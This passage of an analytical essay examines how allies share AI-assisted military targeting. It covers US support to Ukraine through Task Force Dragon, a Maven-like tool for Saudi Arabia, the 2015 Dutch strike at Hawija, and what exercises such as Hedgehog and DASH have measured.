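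The division of labour also makes the two countries' software hard to compare. Finding a ship in a satellite image is mostly a matter of recognising it, while a leader's location has to be inferred from phones, cameras and the habits of bodyguards. Israel's systems may look more autonomous in this war partly because Israel took the targets that a person cannot check by looking at a picture.

The strike that killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei shows that a decision to attack may have little to do with fast software. Israeli intelligence had followed the meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year, and the two militaries had included an attack on them in the joint plan. Shortly before the war, Israel learned that a meeting had moved from the evening of 28 February to the morning, so the allies brought the strike forward. People had chosen the target long before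 then, although software may have helped to find the meeting.

Even with rich data, a strike could miss the people expected to be in the building. In early March Israel bombed the headquarters of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, expecting dozens of members to be there, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official said the aim was to stop the meeting, not to kill the members. That is possible, but it is also a convenient explanation for missing them.

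### "Points of interest" for Ukraine

The United States found targets that the Ukrainian army then attacked. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, reports that more than 300 people from the headquarters of the 18th Airborne Corps deployed to Wiesbaden, Germany, under Donahue in February 2022. The corps had developed MSS in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, and The Economist reports that Maven was used to help Ukraine from 2022.

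Each morning American and Ukrainian officers agreed on which Russian units, equipment or infrastructure to prioritize. Intelligence officers then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages to locate them, according to a summary in the Deccan Herald. The American-led group, Task Force Dragon, sent Ukraine the coordinates.

The Americans called these positions "points of interest" and an approaching aircraft a "track of interest". Biden administration officials worried that the word "target" would provoke Russia and give it grounds to claim that the United States had joined the war.

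Calling targets "points of interest" makes little difference under the definitions used here. From May 2022, the task force sent each point of interest with its coordinates and a priority level. An officer who gives an army the position of a Russian launcher and ranks it above others, knowing that the army intends to attack such launchers, has in effect nominated a target.

The task force gave Ukraine little information beyond the coordinates. To protect its sources, it did not reveal how it had found a position, so a Ukrainian officer couldn't tell whether a point came from a clear image, an intercepted call or a software prediction. Ukrainian troops could often send a drone to look. When they couldn't, they had to rely on the Americans' checks.

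Delays initially limited what the arrangement could do. In March 2022, intelligence reached Ukraine 30 minutes to an hour after American agencies received it, which would be far too late to strike a launcher that stops for ten minutes. Jones reports that the exchange later became faster and that one Ukrainian official described it as real-time.

The United States left the final decision to Ukraine but controlled which American intelligence Ukraine received. At first it withheld targeting data that would help Ukraine retake the occupied Donbas and Crimea, then lifted this limit in April 2022. It continued to withhold the locations of Russia's most senior leaders and intelligence for strikes on Russian territory. These limits worked like national caveats on data. Ukrainian commanders were free to attack such targets but had to find them without American help.

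American influence was greater when Ukraine used HIMARS, a US-supplied rocket launcher. Task Force Dragon reviewed Ukraine's target lists, advised it where to put the launchers and suggested when to fire. So although Ukraine approved the strikes, American staff helped to detect targets, nominate them and match weapons to them.

The sinking of the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, shows how a military that shares a location can lose control of how it is used. In April 2022 American naval officers identified the ship during a routine call with their Ukrainian counterparts. Ukraine soon sank it with missiles. American officials were angry and alarmed because Ukraine hadn't told them it was planning an attack. They kept sharing the positions of Russian ships, though they now had reason to expect that Ukraine would use them for attacks.

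Much of this account comes from a March 2025 New York Times investigation by Adam Entous. Jones relies heavily on it, and the Deccan Herald's summary also draws on it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. News reports from 2022 support parts of the account, including the changes in the sharing rules and the American help in locating the *Moskva*.

Maven's contribution is harder to measure. The corps retrained Maven's algorithms for snow and tanks early in the war, so the software certainly did more than display maps. But no published account seems to separate the points of interest that Maven detected from those that analysts found in intercepts, or to count how many were wrong. Ukraine is good evidence that one army can do most of the target generation for another, but it leaves unclear how much of that work the software did.

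### A similar tool in Saudi Arabia

The United States appears to have gone further with Saudi Arabia, which is fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. In September 2026 CNN reported that 100 to 200 American personnel were helping Saudi officers use a targeting tool similar to Maven, according to UA.News' *US provides Saudi Arabia with AI targeting tool*. The tool gives the officers a nearly live picture of the battlefield. Officials said Americans took no direct part in the air strikes and did not refuel Saudi aircraft, according to Axadle's *US expands intelligence support for Saudi-led campaign against Yemen's Houthis*.

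In Ukraine, American staff chose which positions to send. A Saudi officer who uses the tool directly may see many more detections, including doubtful ones that an American analyst would have discarded. That would give the Saudis more freedom and more responsibility for checking detections. Whether this happens depends on how the Americans have set up the tool and how closely they supervise its use.

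The Houthis fire missiles from trucks in mountains and canyons, move quickly and use decoys, so mistaken detections are a serious risk. It is unclear what a Saudi officer must verify before a strike. American rules on training and human judgement would not automatically bind Saudi forces, even if they used the same software. All of this rests on remarks by unnamed officials that other outlets reported second-hand, so it supports no firm conclusion about Saudi practice.

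### Hawija, before the software

Relying on an ally's target file was a problem before Maven. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb workshop in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside went off and devastated the surrounding district. At least 70 civilians died. A 2022 study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the Iraqi group Al-Ghad and Utrecht University put the figure at 85 or more.

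There is no sign that AI helped select the workshop, and the Pentagon did not start Project Maven until 2017. A Dutch officer held a red card, the protection that coalitions usually rely on, and could have kept the aircraft out of the strike.

The officer's main difficulty was a lack of independent information. A commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and could do little to check it. Planners assumed that no civilians lived in the industrial area around the workshop, but families had settled there. The coalition's method for estimating civilian harm also didn't account for the explosion of whatever was stored inside the target.

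Modern software might have shown the Dutch officer recent images of washing lines and children between the workshops, which could have been enough reason to refuse the strike. But if the officer could see only what the United States had chosen to release, a better map would have shown the same assumption more clearly. A program that ranked munitions by their own blast would also have underestimated the danger, because most of the destruction came from explosives already at the site.

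Of the cases here, Hawija has the strongest official account, which took almost ten years to appear. The Dutch public didn't learn that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack until October 2019, when the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS revealed it. A full account of how allies shared targets in Iran may also take years.

### What exercises have measured

Exercises should provide better comparisons, because the organisers know where every practice target is and can publish the results without exposing a real operation. So far, the public results mostly cover speed.

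Britain took its ASGARD prototype to Hedgehog, an exercise that Estonia hosted in May 2025 with more than 16,000 troops. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that, at the same exercise, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy had used Ukraine's Delta software to find NATO forces and coordinate drone attacks on them. In roughly half a day, they scored mock kills on 17 armoured vehicles and carried out about 30 other simulated strikes.

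The result is impressive, and worrying for NATO, but the troops had reportedly done little to hide, and the Ukrainians brought years of combat experience as well as software. Nobody published how many of Delta's detections were wrong. The exercise also did not test whether the team would have spotted a school beside one of the vehicles, since the best way to score was to hit as much as possible.

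British and Canadian personnel joined Americans in the US Air Force's DASH experiments, which test AI tools for managing a simulated air battle. The Air Force reported that in one round in 2025, the best program's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people working without the software, who took about 19 minutes.

The DASH result applies to weapon matching, where a program can quickly compare aircraft, fuel and distance. It doesn't show that software is twice as good at deciding what to attack, because the participants solved battle problems and didn't check whether old target files were still accurate. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published separate results for the American, British and Canadian personnel, who may have reviewed the same suggestions differently.

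Tollast and colleagues mention that forces in recent NATO exercises diverted sensors to less important activity. A faster system can make this worse if every new detection prompts someone to send a drone for a closer look.

An exercise could produce the record that is missing from real wars. If one country's software nominated the targets and another country's staff reviewed the files, the organisers could plant the errors suggested earlier and record which warnings were lost before the files reached the reviewers. Allied armies already hold exercises with most of the necessary people and equipment, so the main obstacle is probably that some of them would dislike the results.
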